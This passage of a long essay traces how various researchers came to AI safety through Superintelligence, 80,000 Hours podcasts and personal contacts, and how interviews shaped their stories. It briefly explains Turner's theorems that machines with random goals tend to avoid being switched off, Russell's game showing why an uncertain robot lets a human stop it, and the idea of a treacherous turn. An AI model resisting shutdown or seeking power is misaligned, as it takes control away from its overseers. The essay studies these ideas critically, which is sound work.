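Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, raised a different doubt in Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He thought the classic argument described one system jumping from modest ability to overwhelming power. If abilities grow gradually instead, people should see small versions of each failure first and have time to learn from them. That would weaken the argument that people must get everything right on the first attempt, though they can ignore the warnings.

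Readers who admired *Superintelligence* often mention its style as well as its arguments. The interviewer in *Letter from Utopia*, a published interview with Bostrom, recalled "meticulous, cosmos-encompassing thought experiments" and lucid prose that described emergencies calmly. The book inspired the interviewer to study how public intellectuals write, rather than to go into AI safety. Scott Alexander, reviewing Russell's *Human Compatible* on the blog Slate Star Codex, called *Superintelligence* "unabashedly a weird book" that explores outrageous scenarios with no excuse except that they might come true.

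Sceptics thought the same qualities explained too much of the book's success. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski set out the argument in order to reject it in a piece on Idle Words, also titled *Superintelligence*, and called it an idea that eats smart people. Wilks (2019), a professor of AI lecturing at Gresham College in London, suspected that science fiction was one of Bostrom's motives for reviving an old notion, and noted the applause from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking. Someone who says "*Superintelligence* convinced me" could therefore mean that they were persuaded by a chain of reasoning, a vivid picture, or the discovery that famous people were worried, though none of this affects whether the argument is sound.

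### Four readers

Turner told his interviewer that the book convinced him AI safety was a big problem and led him to look into whether he was suited to working on it. He never mentions the book in *Swimming Upstream*, which he wrote in 2018 within months of the events. There he credits the Sequences with nearly every change in his life, and attributes much of his career change to a conversation in a taxi with Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR. He was telling her how he was preparing for work on AI safety when she asked, "Why are you working on molecules, then?" He writes that this question changed the trajectory of his professional life.

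The versions are consistent if the book changed Turner's belief and Salamon's question led to his decision. The dates support this, because Turner says that in January 2018 he had come to terms with the problem only weeks earlier. That puts his change of belief near the end of 2017, the year he says he read Bostrom.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, was offering summer internships and asked applicants for a research proposal. Turner had not yet read any results in the field. He opened *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 29-page paper listing practical research questions, chose the one he liked best and had an idea after about twenty minutes. He distrusted the idea and ran experiments to try to break it, but it held up, and CHAI accepted him. He then asked for advice from friends on CFAR's staff, its alumni mailing list, and researchers at MIRI and elsewhere.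 Someone who had read the same book without these contacts could have reached the same belief and kept working on molecules.

Turner says in a footnote that he did not fit the story to the Sequences afterwards and that he had each of the essays in mind at the time. He also left in a piece of reasoning he no longer accepted, because he thought removing it would be dishonest. That makes the essay better evidence of his thinking in 2018 than an interview he gave several years later. The posts listed on his website, TurnTrout, cover textbooks on set theory, linear algebra and analysis, which confirms that he set about learning the mathematics.

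As a researcher, Turner worked on the step about power. A small example shows the idea behind his theorems. Suppose a machine can either let its owners switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Pick its goal at random, favouring no outcome over any other. Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to be the best one, so staying on is the better choice in three cases out of four. With n outcomes open to a machine that stays on, the share is

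n / (n + 1)

which approaches 1 as n grows. Turner and his colleagues proved much more general results of this kind. Thorstad argues that such theorems still fail to show what the case for catastrophe needs.

By 2024 Turner largely agreed, and in an essay on his site he called one passage of *Superintelligence* "nonsense". In that passage, Bostrom had written that reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives a numerical reward for the results, typically creates a system that seeks to maximise its reward. Turner replied that reward controls how strongly training adjusts the system, and that the method does not guarantee a system that seeks reward. He regretted that this confusion had led him to spend thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems. He also objected to arguments that count possible goals, since training does not pick a goal at random.

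Readers disputed this in comments on the LessWrong version, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. One called it "a deeply confused post", arguing that Bostrom meant systems that keep learning as they act and that plan for distant results, and that newer AI was already moving beyond the kind Turner had in mind. Another quoted Bostrom's description of the algorithms he was thinking of, which differ from Turner's examples.

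Turner stayed in AI safety instead of returning to chemistry, but he now had other worries, including misuse by governments and the concentration of power in whoever owns the systems. People's reasons for staying in a field can be quite different from their reasons for entering it. A believer in the original argument might say that he had learned enough to find better reasons, while a sociologist would point out that by 2024 he had a career and colleagues in the field.

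Stephen Casper had been interested in effective altruism since high school and was active in his university's club. He was studying biology and bioinformatics when he read *Superintelligence*, and he switched to statistics and machine learning. He tried research as an undergraduate, found he wanted to continue, took an internship at CHAI and began a doctorate at MIT.

Scott Emmons did research on networks in high school. In his first year at university, he took an ethics course and read Peter Singer's *Practical Ethics*, which got him interested in utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. *Superintelligence* and articles by 80,000 Hours then turned his general interest in research toward AI safety, and he went to Berkeley for his doctorate.

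Both were already interested in doing good before they read *Superintelligence*, and the book gave them a subject to work on, so the usual description of them as people converted by a book is only partly right. A student without that interest might have enjoyed the book and gone back to bioinformatics. Members of effective altruism clubs in those years also quite likely heard of the book from other members, in which case the clubs deserve some of the credit it receives.

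Ondrej Bajgar's path was slower and less direct. As a mathematics student he read "The AI Revolution", a long two-part article on Wait But Why, a blog that explains large subjects with jokes and stick figures. The second part opens with a quotation from Bostrom, so Bajgar met some of the ideas in *Superintelligence* second-hand. The article persuaded him that AI would be enormously important, and he began teaching himself machine learning, but not safety. He took a job at IBM Watson, where he worked on getting machines to understand text.

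Bajgar became worried later, at the big AI conferences he attended for work. The field was moving fast, and he gradually came to feel that people were not paying attention to the long-term effects. He joined the research scholars programme at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and two years later started a doctorate at Oxford. Reading about the danger had first led him to build AI, much as the idea of the Singularity had led Yudkowsky to. If Bajgar had stayed at IBM, nobody would have collected his story, and he would have taken from the article only that AI was exciting.

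### Starting from the wish to help

Ethan Perez had competed in mathematics at high school and studied computer science. He was looking for a way to do some good with these skills when he came across 80,000 Hours, which suggested that machine learning research could have a large impact. He enjoyed his first project and went on to a doctorate at New York University, where his work moved towards safety, particularly after he read *AI Safety via Debate*, a proposal to have two AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge claims too hard to check alone. He later worked at Anthropic.

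Perez chose machine learning because it looked useful, found he was good at it, and turned to safety once he was already in the field. His story contains no moment of alarm. In Lofland and Skonovd's scheme, it is closer to the experimental pattern, in which people try the practice first, than to the intellectual one. But a website started him on this path, so anyone sorting accounts by what the teller read would group him with Turner.

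Dan Hendrycks, who later founded the Center for AI Safety, came to the field through moral philosophy. In high school he read Shelly Kagan's *The Limits of Morality*, which argues against the belief that morality asks only so much of us and leaves the rest of our lives free. The book drove him to work exceptionally hard but didn't settle what he should work on. During Hendrycks's first year at university, Bastian Stern, who later worked at Open Philanthropy, suggested AI, and Hendrycks chose it over a career in quantitative trading. During his doctorate at Berkeley, he decided to work on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, when most people in AI safety were focusing on reinforcement learning.

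A single piece of advice could redirect him because he had already made the larger decision. To follow such advice, a listener has to accept much less than Bostrom's argument requires, only that AI is a better place to help than the alternatives. Garfinkel gave one version in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), an EA Global talk to effective altruists. He said that someone who cares about the long-term future should look for leverage, meaning something that could go either way and whose result is likely to last. AI might qualify even if no machine resists its owners, for instance because it could make wars more likely.

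People who enter the field through effective altruism have different reasons to leave it. Effective altruists usually rank problems by importance, by how few people already work on them, and by how much additional work would achieve. If thousands of capable researchers take up AI safety, the case for joining them weakens, even though the danger is as real as before. A reader of Bostrom who is simply afraid has no such reason to leave. But someone who wanted only to help could stop believing in the treacherous turn and stay, provided that AI still seemed important for other reasons.

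In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel recalled that over about three years effective altruists had become less confident that AI would advance in sudden jumps or that advanced AI would arrive very soon. Their worries had also become more varied and less gloomy. New evidence could explain some of this change, but he doubted that it explained all of it. He warned that his memory might be exaggerated and his experience unrepresentative. If he was right, newcomers in 2017 and 2020 would have heard noticeably different reasons for entering the field from the same kind of adviser.

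### Karnofsky and the missing experts

Holden Karnofsky first heard the case for AI risk in 2007, seven years before *Superintelligence*, when he and Elie Hassenfeld were starting GiveWell. His exchange with Tallinn was one of several attempts to explain it to him. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, lists others from 2011 to 2013. Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog in 2010 that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the discussion, but he did not think the Singularity Institute was a good place to send money.

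In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) imagined that the institute had built an AI it believed to be safe, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof of its safety. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%. The designers might have chosen the wrong values, formalised the right ones incorrectly, or given the AI a faulty picture of the world, and they would have run no experiment that could reveal the mistake.

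He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, the "tool", which he had already described to Tallinn using Google Maps as an example. Programmers can usually separate what a program calculates from what it does, so they can turn an "agent", which acts on its answers, into a tool, which only shows them. If that were also true of very advanced AI, work on making agents friendly would encourage people to build the more dangerous kind. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and conceded that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing.

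Four years later Karnofsky published a long account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He says his biggest objection had been that nobody with relevant expertise seemed to endorse the institute's case, an objection that required no view about AI. He believed that any important subject had its experts, so he took their silence to mean that they had strong counterarguments and were not bothering to give them.

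This belief began to weaken in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues mostly found the subject uninteresting or feared it would make them look unserious, and that they had no particular refutation in mind. By June 2014 he guessed that people were neglecting a problem they could usefully act on.

Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's Superintelligence before publication and found much the same message MIRI had been giving for years, stated more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or tear it apart. Instead it won public praise, at least one leading AI researcher agreed that there was a real problem, and the criticisms he saw did not impress him. He came across no AI researcher who used his own argument about tools and agents. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that there were no hidden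 counterarguments, and that no academic field could yet claim expertise on the question.

*Superintelligence* changed Karnofsky's mind, though it taught him little that he hadn't already heard. He used its reception as a test. If experts had been keeping strong objections to themselves, a famous book on the subject should have drawn some out. That inference is reasonable, but his own account weakens it, because he came to think that successful machine learning researchers were often too busy to reflect on long-term risks. If so, their failure to refute the book is weak evidence that it is right, and a quick endorsement from them would be too.

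His view of the argument itself also changed, to a lesser extent, as he learned more about deep learning and reinforcement learning. He came to think that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that making an AI system's reasoning transparent might be very hard. These reasons were about the technology and didn't depend on other people's praise for Bostrom.

Karnofsky also calls his changing social circle a factor, though a relatively minor one. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and heard about various people's views through him. Karnofsky is not the best judge of how minor this influence was, since people rarely notice when their housemates are persuading them. But he mentioned it unprompted, and readers can compare his memory with what he wrote in 2010, 2011 and 2012. Hardly any other account of entering the field comes with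 a public record of its author's earlier views.

Karnofsky had a practical reason to write it. In the shorter version, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), he explained that giving money away involves many judgement calls, and that Open Philanthropy had deliberately left much to the judgement of a few individuals. His change of mind therefore affected funding as well as opinion. Open Philanthropy joined in funding the Future of Life Institute's research grants in 2015, and by 2016 Karnofsky considered AI risk an outstanding opportunity for a philanthropist. He also wanted to fund the growth of the effective altruism movement, with Beckstead in charge of the work, and more people would be paid to give students career advice.

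### Russell and the scene on the metro

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, was the leading researcher whose agreement had impressed Karnofsky. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) starts his own story with David Lodge's comic novel *Small World*, in which a young man at a conference asks a panel of famous literary theorists what would follow if everyone agreed with them. They have no idea. Russell thought someone could ask leaders in AI a similar question, "What if you succeed?" In 1995, he and Peter Norvig gave the last section of their textbook roughly that title, but they reached no firm conclusion.

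He describes the change in his views in one sentence, writing that by 2013 he had become convinced that the issue was possibly the most important one facing humanity. He describes no book or conversation that convinced him, but he gives more detail about the events before and after. In November 2013 he told an audience of mostly retired people at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last. The following April, on his way home from Iceland, he went to see *Transcendence* at a Boston cinema because a radio station wanted to interview him about it. In the film, activists shoot a Berkeley professor of AI, and he shrank down in his seat as he watched. Later that month he published an article about the film with Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and after that he was publicly committed.

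People often tell another story about Russell, which Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) calls an epiphany. In 2014, he was on sabbatical in Paris and sang tenor in a choir. He was on the metro to a rehearsal, learning Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* through headphones, when it struck him that what matters is the overall quality of human experience, and that this should therefore be the purpose of AI. De Quetteville's *Will AI rule the world?* includes the same music but dates the story less precisely. Russell mentions in his book that he was living in Paris that spring, which supports the setting.

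By his own dates, Russell had seen the danger the year before the metro ride on which he found part of an answer. He still did not know how a machine could tell what makes human experience good. A few months later, at a meeting in the German foreign ministry, he talked about inverse reinforcement learning with Bostrom, who had written *Superintelligence*. In this technique, which Russell had developed in 1998, a machine watches what someone does and infers what they are trying to achieve. He told Quanta that the conversation "was where the two things came together."

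Russell's argument overlaps with Bostrom's but starts closer to ordinary engineering. AI researchers have normally given a machine an objective and judged it by how well it achieves it. Russell thinks this will become less and less workable in the real world because nobody can state objectives completely and correctly. His example is social media software designed to maximize clicks, which can succeed by showing people what they like, but also by gradually changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict. He proposes building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. These machines would start out uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them from how people behave.

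He and his colleagues use a small game to show why uncertainty helps. Robbie, a robot, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. The room could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, and for simplicity let every value in that range be equally likely. Booking without asking is then worth +10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Robbie asks first, Harriet will agree only when the value is above zero. That happens 60% of the time, and in those cases the room is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth

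0.6 × 30 = 18

Robbie does best by letting Harriet stop it. If Robbie were certain what she wanted, it would gain nothing by asking and would have no such reason to leave her in control. The result assumes that Harriet knows what she wants and chooses accordingly, and Russell accepts that real people often don't.

A DeepMind system that taught itself to play Atari games could have strengthened Russell's view but not started it, because DeepMind first published the result in December 2013, a month after his talk in Dulwich. Quanta notes that the system had astonished researchers shortly before the metro ride. Russell was struck by it too. "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed," he said, according to the World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015).

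Russell's standing carried his argument to people who had not listened to others. Alexander wrote in his review that *Human Compatible* was important partly because it proved that top scientists now considered AI safety worth writing books about, and that Russell somehow makes the risk not sound weird. In a comment that the publisher printed at the front of the book, the computer scientist Judea Pearl wrote that it had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns", and he contrasted Russell, a leading authority on AI, with "outside alarmists and futurists". Publishers print such praise to sell copies, but Pearl's reason resembles the one Karnofsky gave in 2016 and the one Tallinn reported for Huw Price. Karnofsky's and Pearl's judgments both drew on Russell's, so a newcomer would be wrong to count the three as independent.

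## How interviewers came to collect these stories, 2017 to 2022

Unlike Russell and Karnofsky, most of the students who read *Superintelligence* or 80,000 Hours articles were not prominent enough to publish their own accounts, and their stories exist because somebody asked for them. Interviewers began asking regularly around 2017, when 80,000 Hours started a podcast and had Dario Amodei on its third episode. Its host, Robert Wiblin, introduced it as a show about the world's most pressing problems and how listeners could use their careers to solve them, so guests' careers were part of the subject from the beginning.

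An episode from March 2018, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), includes an early form of the question. Leike had recently joined DeepMind's safety team. Wiblin asked him why AI safety was such a pressing problem, then discussed the research at length before asking, "what path in your career did you take to end up working at DeepMind?" Leike answered in about forty words, mostly listing his degrees: mathematics and computer science in Freiburg, a master's, and a doctorate in machine learning at the Australian National University. Wiblin, who had studied at the same university, asked about his supervisor and life in Canberra, and then which career decisions Leike thought he had got right. The exchange doesn't cover how Leike came to worry about AI.

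### Two engineers who left their doctorates

*PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), the episode that later interviewers took as their model, came out that November. In it, Wiblin talked to Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler, who had both given up doctorates to become engineers at AI laboratories. After four questions about their current jobs, he asked, "Can you say a bit of why you decided to work on artificial intelligence?"

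Olsson's answer ran to about 400 words. She had always been interested in minds and machines, but she found her doctorate in computational neuroscience solitary and slow, and she expected to end up doing data science for a company she didn't care about. Then she wrote to Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI whom she knew slightly from MIT, and asked if he had any jobs. He was hiring software engineers. Deep learning was growing, and she cheerfully admitted to "ordinary reasons of career prestige and high pay". Many of her friends also worried about the long-term effects of AI, so she thought she would go somewhere people talked about the subject and find out what was happening. Once there, she was struck by how few people were thinking seriously about the long term, and she began to turn her career toward those questions.

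This is close to Lofland and Skonovd's experimental pattern, because she took the job first and her conviction grew afterwards. Friends and an acquaintance matter more in her answer than anything she had read. She says she was unhappy in her doctorate for a long time without knowing why, and she calls the reasons she now gives hypotheses.

Ziegler's answer was less than half as long. He had come to AI safety through effective altruism, had heard more about it over the years, and had become "increasingly convinced" that AI would matter enormously. Wiblin then asked how Ziegler had got to OpenAI rather than what had convinced him, since most computer science graduates could not expect to easily get a job there.

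Ziegler answered that question much more fully. Stanford had accepted him for a doctorate in machine learning, although his undergraduate research was in formal verification. He went on leave after two weeks. He had a lot of catching up to do and no research plan that he thought would make a real difference. He had also run his raw genetic data through an unapproved online service, which told him just as term was starting that he had a rare heart condition. Tests later showed that he didn't. He took a couple of months to think and helped with a project at CHAI, the Berkeley research group. Then he spent six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI. He and a housemate worked through about fifty papers on deep reinforcement learning, one or two a day, and he rebuilt some of the systems in them, sometimes coding for twelve hours at a stretch. OpenAI and MIRI both offered him jobs.

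The show notes simplify Ziegler's story. They begin after he had dropped out and needed to decide what to do next, and they compare his six weeks of preparation with the six years a doctorate might have taken. They include the papers and the long days of coding, but the false diagnosis appears only as a separate topic, in advice for people considering a genetic test. Although listeners could not use the diagnosis as a model, it may have had as much to do with his leaving Stanford as anything else.

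### Stories that listeners could follow

80,000 Hours was open about wanting the episode to help listeners follow its guests into the field. The notes say that Olsson's accompanying step-by-step guide would help others "copy her and Daniel's success". Wiblin said the Effective Altruism Grants programme might pay living expenses for listeners who couldn't afford to retrain. Both guests thought other people could take the same route, though Olsson limited her claim to 2018, when some research teams were ready to hire engineers with no background in the field.

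Advice of this kind affects what interviewers ask guests to remember. A useful answer gives steps that listeners can follow, in a sensible order, starting not too far from where they are now. Ziegler's reading list does this. Listeners can't copy Olsson's acquaintance with Brockman, so it helps them only through the general rule she drew from it, which was that people should just apply because they might already be ready. Leike's episode also favors steps that listeners can follow. He told Wiblin that his hiring had been atypical, because DeepMind was still building its safety team and all three founders interviewed him. The episode's introduction leaves this out and lists instructions, from an undergraduate degree to "get yourself hired".

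Even unusual careers can become lessons for other people. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, discusses the Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 to work on his own projects. He thinks the money mattered less than the endorsement, since the adults in his life "totally came around" once he had it. He also says people often email him to ask whether they should go to university. 80,000 Hours' *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work* (2025) compiles advice from sixteen former guests and includes a segment on being open to randomness, which presents luck as something people can practise.

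80,000 Hours also needed stories to show donors that it worked. In his introduction to the Olsson and Ziegler interview, Wiblin asked anyone whose career plans the organisation had changed to fill in a survey. "If we couldn't find out those stories, 80,000 Hours wouldn't exist," he said. Nothing suggests that anyone made stories up, but respondents had to decide how much credit to give the podcast, and the survey went to people who liked it. Someone who changed careers mainly because of a flatmate, but also listened to the show, could honestly credit the show.

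### The same guest on other programmes

Leike later appeared on several podcasts, so readers can compare his accounts to see how much his story depended on who was asking. The Future of Life Institute had started a series of conversations on AI alignment across technical and other fields, hosted by Lucas Perry. In *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Perry asked Leike to begin by "taking us through your journey in the field of AI", and also asked about his early interest in mathematics and his time as a doctoral student.

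This time Leike answered in nearly 190 words, beginning with a detail missing from the 2018 version. Around 2012, while studying for his master's, he was wondering what to do with his career and "reading a whole bunch of stuff online", which got him interested in artificial general intelligence and its safety. He then came across Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that predicts the future by weighing every possible computer program, so it could never run on a real machine. He chose his doctorate to study it.

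The two answers are compatible but leave different impressions. In 2018 Leike advised listeners to get a doctorate in machine learning and turn to safety when they felt confident of their skills, perhaps in its later years. His own interest in safety came before his doctorate, and during it he worked with MIRI on a theoretical problem about agents that have to predict one another. Someone who had heard only the 2018 interview could easily suppose that he had followed the path he recommended. He had told Wiblin that starting the doctorate when he did was a very good decision. He told Perry, whose listeners cared more about the research, that his mistake at the time had been getting lost in technical details that mattered mainly for publishing papers.

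Perry did not ask what Leike had been reading online, which might have been LessWrong, Hutter's papers or something else. This is the most interesting gap in the interview for anyone studying how people enter the field. He asked instead what Leike had learned from AIXI, and then about his move from theory to experiments, which took up nearly four minutes. Leike explained the move well and in some detail. DeepMind's game-playing systems had shown that deep reinforcement learning worked, theory explained little about why, and he could now test ideas on real systems. He gave his reasons for caring about safety in only a few sentences.

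The first episode of Perry's series, the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, had gone much the same way. Perry began by asking Hadfield-Menell about his work and interests and "how has that led you to where you are today?" Hadfield-Menell answered in about 45 seconds. Towards the end of his first year as a doctoral student, he was working on robotics when his adviser came back from a sabbatical and started talking about the existential risks of AI. About a year later he made the problem his main subject. Perry summed this up as a shift from practical robotics to safety, then asked him to define inverse reinforcement learning.

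The adviser was almost certainly Stuart Russell, who was one of Hadfield-Menell's three supervisors and had spent the spring of 2014 in Paris. If so, within months his epiphany on the metro had also influenced a student who had not been looking for a cause. This is a clear case of recruitment through an acquaintance, but the account takes up two sentences because neither man had come to discuss it.

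The question mattered less on two other shows. Daniel Filan, then a doctoral student at CHAI, launched AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, in December 2020. He describes it as conversations with researchers about their papers, meant to give a sense of why the work exists and how it might help prevent a catastrophe. According to CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021), the first three guests all came from CHAI, so Filan may well have known their histories already. AXRP's (2021) long interview with Paul Christiano has a late section headed "About Paul", which covers how he does research and then where he disagrees with others in the field. Christiano mentions his training in theoretical computer science earlier, but only to explain how little he knows about the history of other sciences.

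Michaël Trazzi set up The Inside View for guests to discuss their "inside views" of existential risk, meaning predictions based on the details of the problem rather than on how similar cases turned out. He used biography as an introduction, asking Evan Hubinger of MIRI for a quick recap of how long he had worked there, what he did and what he had done before, to give viewers context. Viewers who want to know whether an argument is right have little reason to care about the early influences of the person making it.

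By 2023 Leike was co-leading a large safety project at OpenAI, and the hosts told his story for him. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Filan said Leike had spent four years at DeepMind before moving to OpenAI, then asked about the new team. Wiblin, who had him back on 80,000 Hours, listed his doctorate under Hutter, a short stay at Bostrom's institute and the job at DeepMind. Both introductions now presented his history as credentials that showed why he was worth listening to, but left out his online reading as a master's student and his reasons for taking up the work.

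### Eleven researchers and a warning

Until 2022, these were single interviews. That year Nonlinear, an organisation trying to improve AI safety research, published a collection. *How to become an AI safety researcher* says the episode with Olsson and Ziegler inspired it. The episode had "great personal stories and advice", and the interviewer wanted the same from more people.

Nonlinear first invited people who were undecided about the field to send in questions. They wanted to know about boring tasks, job security, salaries and whether an adviser had to share their concerns. One asked what happens to people who leave the field, and another asked what proportion of independent researchers get a second grant when the first runs out. Interviews with people still in the field can hardly answer these last two questions.

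The interviewer talked to eleven people from a range of organisations and specialities. All had studied STEM subjects, most often computer science or mathematics, and most had done research as undergraduates. Three had dropped out of doctorates, and nearly all the others had finished or were working on one. Many had been through a programme for beginners at MIRI, CHAI or the Future of Humanity Institute. All were at least familiar with effective altruism or the rationalist community, and most were active in one or both. These are the interviews in which three people credited *Superintelligence* and three credited 80,000 Hours.

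The eleven are Turner, Shovelain, Kumar, Wentworth, Saunders, Bajgar, Hendrycks, Perez, Casper, Emmons and Vael Gates. Gates went to Berkeley for a doctorate in neuroscience and met CHAI through an interest in computational models of the mind. CHAI then introduced Gates to effective altruism, the rationalists and AI safety. Gates asked not to be counted as an AI safety researcher, so eleven is a slight overcount.

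Most of the text is advice about which mathematics to learn, how many papers to read and how to develop good judgement about research problems. The life stories come at the end, one short paragraph each, in the interviewer's words. Readers don't see the questions or the answers, so they cannot tell whether someone brought up *Superintelligence* unprompted or was asked about influential books. The wrong dates in Wentworth's and Kumar's stories could be their mistakes or the interviewer's. The paragraphs also leave things out. Only Perez's and Emmons's mention 80,000 Hours, although the summary counts three people.

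Emmons named both the book and the website, so the two groups of three contain at most five people in total, and at least six of the eleven named neither. McLean (2024), who interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety*, warned readers that when some of them held a view, the rest did not necessarily disagree, because not every subject came up in every conversation. Similarly, someone who didn't name *Superintelligence* may have been influenced by it and talked about something else.

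Not every interviewer asked how people had joined the field. McLean asked instead when human-level AI would arrive, how it might cause a catastrophe, what would prevent one and what mistakes the field had made. He also asked people to answer from their own model of the world and avoid deferring to others. That makes sense for a study of opinions, but it leaves out most traces of whom people learned those opinions from.

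Nonlinear's interviewer warned that the eleven interviewees were not a random sample and that readers should consider survivorship bias, the error of judging a route only by the people who completed it. *What is it like doing AI safety work*, the second part of the series, repeats the warning and adds that the interviews were by then about a year old. Suppose, for example, that thirty readers of *Superintelligence* became safety researchers. Interviews with them would sound the same whether forty readers had tried or four thousand, but a student deciding whether to follow them would want to know how many had tried.

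The finding that all eleven knew effective altruism or the rationalist community has another weakness. The series appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, and an interviewer who finds people through that movement will mostly find people who know it. An Anthropic employee replied there that a survey of the company's technical staff had found nobody with a doctorate in machine learning, whereas the usual route among the eleven was a doctorate, many of them in that field. The employee thought Anthropic was unusual too, but saw it as part of a wider shift towards experimental work.

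### Who gets asked

In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd argues that outlets like 80,000 Hours favour researchers and academics over people who start organisations. Kidd co-directs MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. He says that when the 80,000 Hours podcast does invite a founder, it is almost always one who also does research, and that people who run training programmes get little attention. He blames the culture of the field, which he thinks admires "wizard power", such as producing an original result, more than "king power", such as assembling a large group of researchers. He wants someone to start a podcast about founders and their journeys.

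Kidd admits that being a founder gives him a conflict of interest, and says that many of his claims need more evidence. One reader objected that the obvious founders in AI safety were those of Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind, and that the best organisations came from people who had also written a lot. On that view, a show that interviews researchers will reach many of the important founders anyway. 80,000 Hours now says that it invites guests from a wide range of careers, including activists, entrepreneurs and policymakers, but this description doesn't show how many guests came from each.

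Whoever is right about status, omitting the people who run courses and fellowships matters for the history of recruitment. Researchers can describe being persuaded, but the organizers know who applied, who was turned away and who introduced whom. A collection of stories without their accounts will tend to overstate the influence of books.

Kidd's own interview on a newer show, Into AI Safety, illustrates this. Its host, Jacob Haimes, wants to help people of any background join conversations about how to govern AI. In his second question, Haimes noted that Kidd had gone from a physics doctorate to running MATS, and asked, "How did that come about and what went into the decision?" Kidd spoke for nearly two minutes without describing any moment when he became convinced that AI was dangerous. He had run an effective altruism group at his Australian university for three or four years. He took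 an online course on AI safety, and the organisers of the first MATS programme chose him and four others from it. He visited Berkeley and gave the organisers a list of suggestions, and they invited him to help with the next round. Most of them then left, in what he called "the standard startup story".

Wiblin had mostly helped his guests explain their success, but Haimes treated his guest's path as a product of institutions that a listener might want to question. He asked Kidd what it had been like to hold some authority while a niche subject became widely known, rather than how listeners could follow the same path. Kidd said that it hadn't felt like authority at the time. When Kidd explained that MATS had modelled its choice of mentors on the experts its main funder consulted, Haimes called this a red flag, or perhaps an orange one, and Kidd defended the arrangement. Haimes, who lives in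 Colorado, also asked what happens to committed people who can't or won't move to the San Francisco Bay Area.

Kidd recommended moving to the Bay Area if at all possible, but he also remembered that in the summer of 2022, when money was plentiful, many hopeful newcomers arrived and "very few people got jobs." He thought they had come about two years too early. Because most of them had not found jobs, an interviewer looking for AI safety researchers that year would have had no reason to call them.

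## Slow, reluctant and failed conversions

Interviewers also had little reason to call people who had heard the arguments about AI risk and disliked them. The surviving stories from such people are mostly ones they posted themselves, often because their own reactions puzzled or embarrassed them.

Julia Wise read a lot of LessWrong in the summer of 2011 and did not want resources to go to AI risk. In a later essay, she lists three reasons that she thinks influenced her, although she didn't spell them out at the time. She was devoted to global health and didn't want it to have a competitor. The only concrete way to help with AI seemed to be giving money to MIRI, and she didn't understand what MIRI was doing or how it would help. The people involved also all seemed to be "California tech guys", which wasn't her culture. Her conscious thoughts at the time were that she could see how AI with the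 wrong goals might end everything, but there was so much suffering in the world that perhaps this wouldn't be so bad, and she didn't know what anyone could do about it anyway.

Wise had accepted much of the argument six years before it worried her. In 2017 a friend and co-worker, who had once worked at an early version of MIRI, talked to some old friends and became alarmed at how soon powerful AI might arrive. The friend was a former civil rights lawyer from Detroit and a member of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. "She felt like My People," Wise writes. Wise began to feel viscerally that AI could be very bad for everything she cared about. When she looked again at what could be done, she found more projects than before, including policy work that she could follow more easily than MIRI's.

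Wise changed her mind mostly because she had company, though the friend also brought news from people close to the research, which was a reason to reconsider. For years she had been meeting effective altruists who worried about AI, but she needed to hear the concern from someone she identified with. She mentions two other influences that wouldn't appear in an argument about AI. Her doubts about whether most lives are worth living were stronger when she was depressed, and after she had children she felt strongly that they should have long lives.

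Wise now thinks her early resistance came more from group identity than from logic, and says she should have taken her annoyance at "AI people" as a warning. She may be too hard on herself, since a convert looking back can mistake a reasonable objection for a prejudice. Karnofsky published similar doubts about the institute in 2012 and presented them as arguments.

The practical effects of the change were also modest. Much of the obvious work on AI already had funding, so Wise continued giving to global health and to building the effective altruism movement. She kept her job and encouraged others to consider working on global catastrophes.

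### Changing one belief at a time

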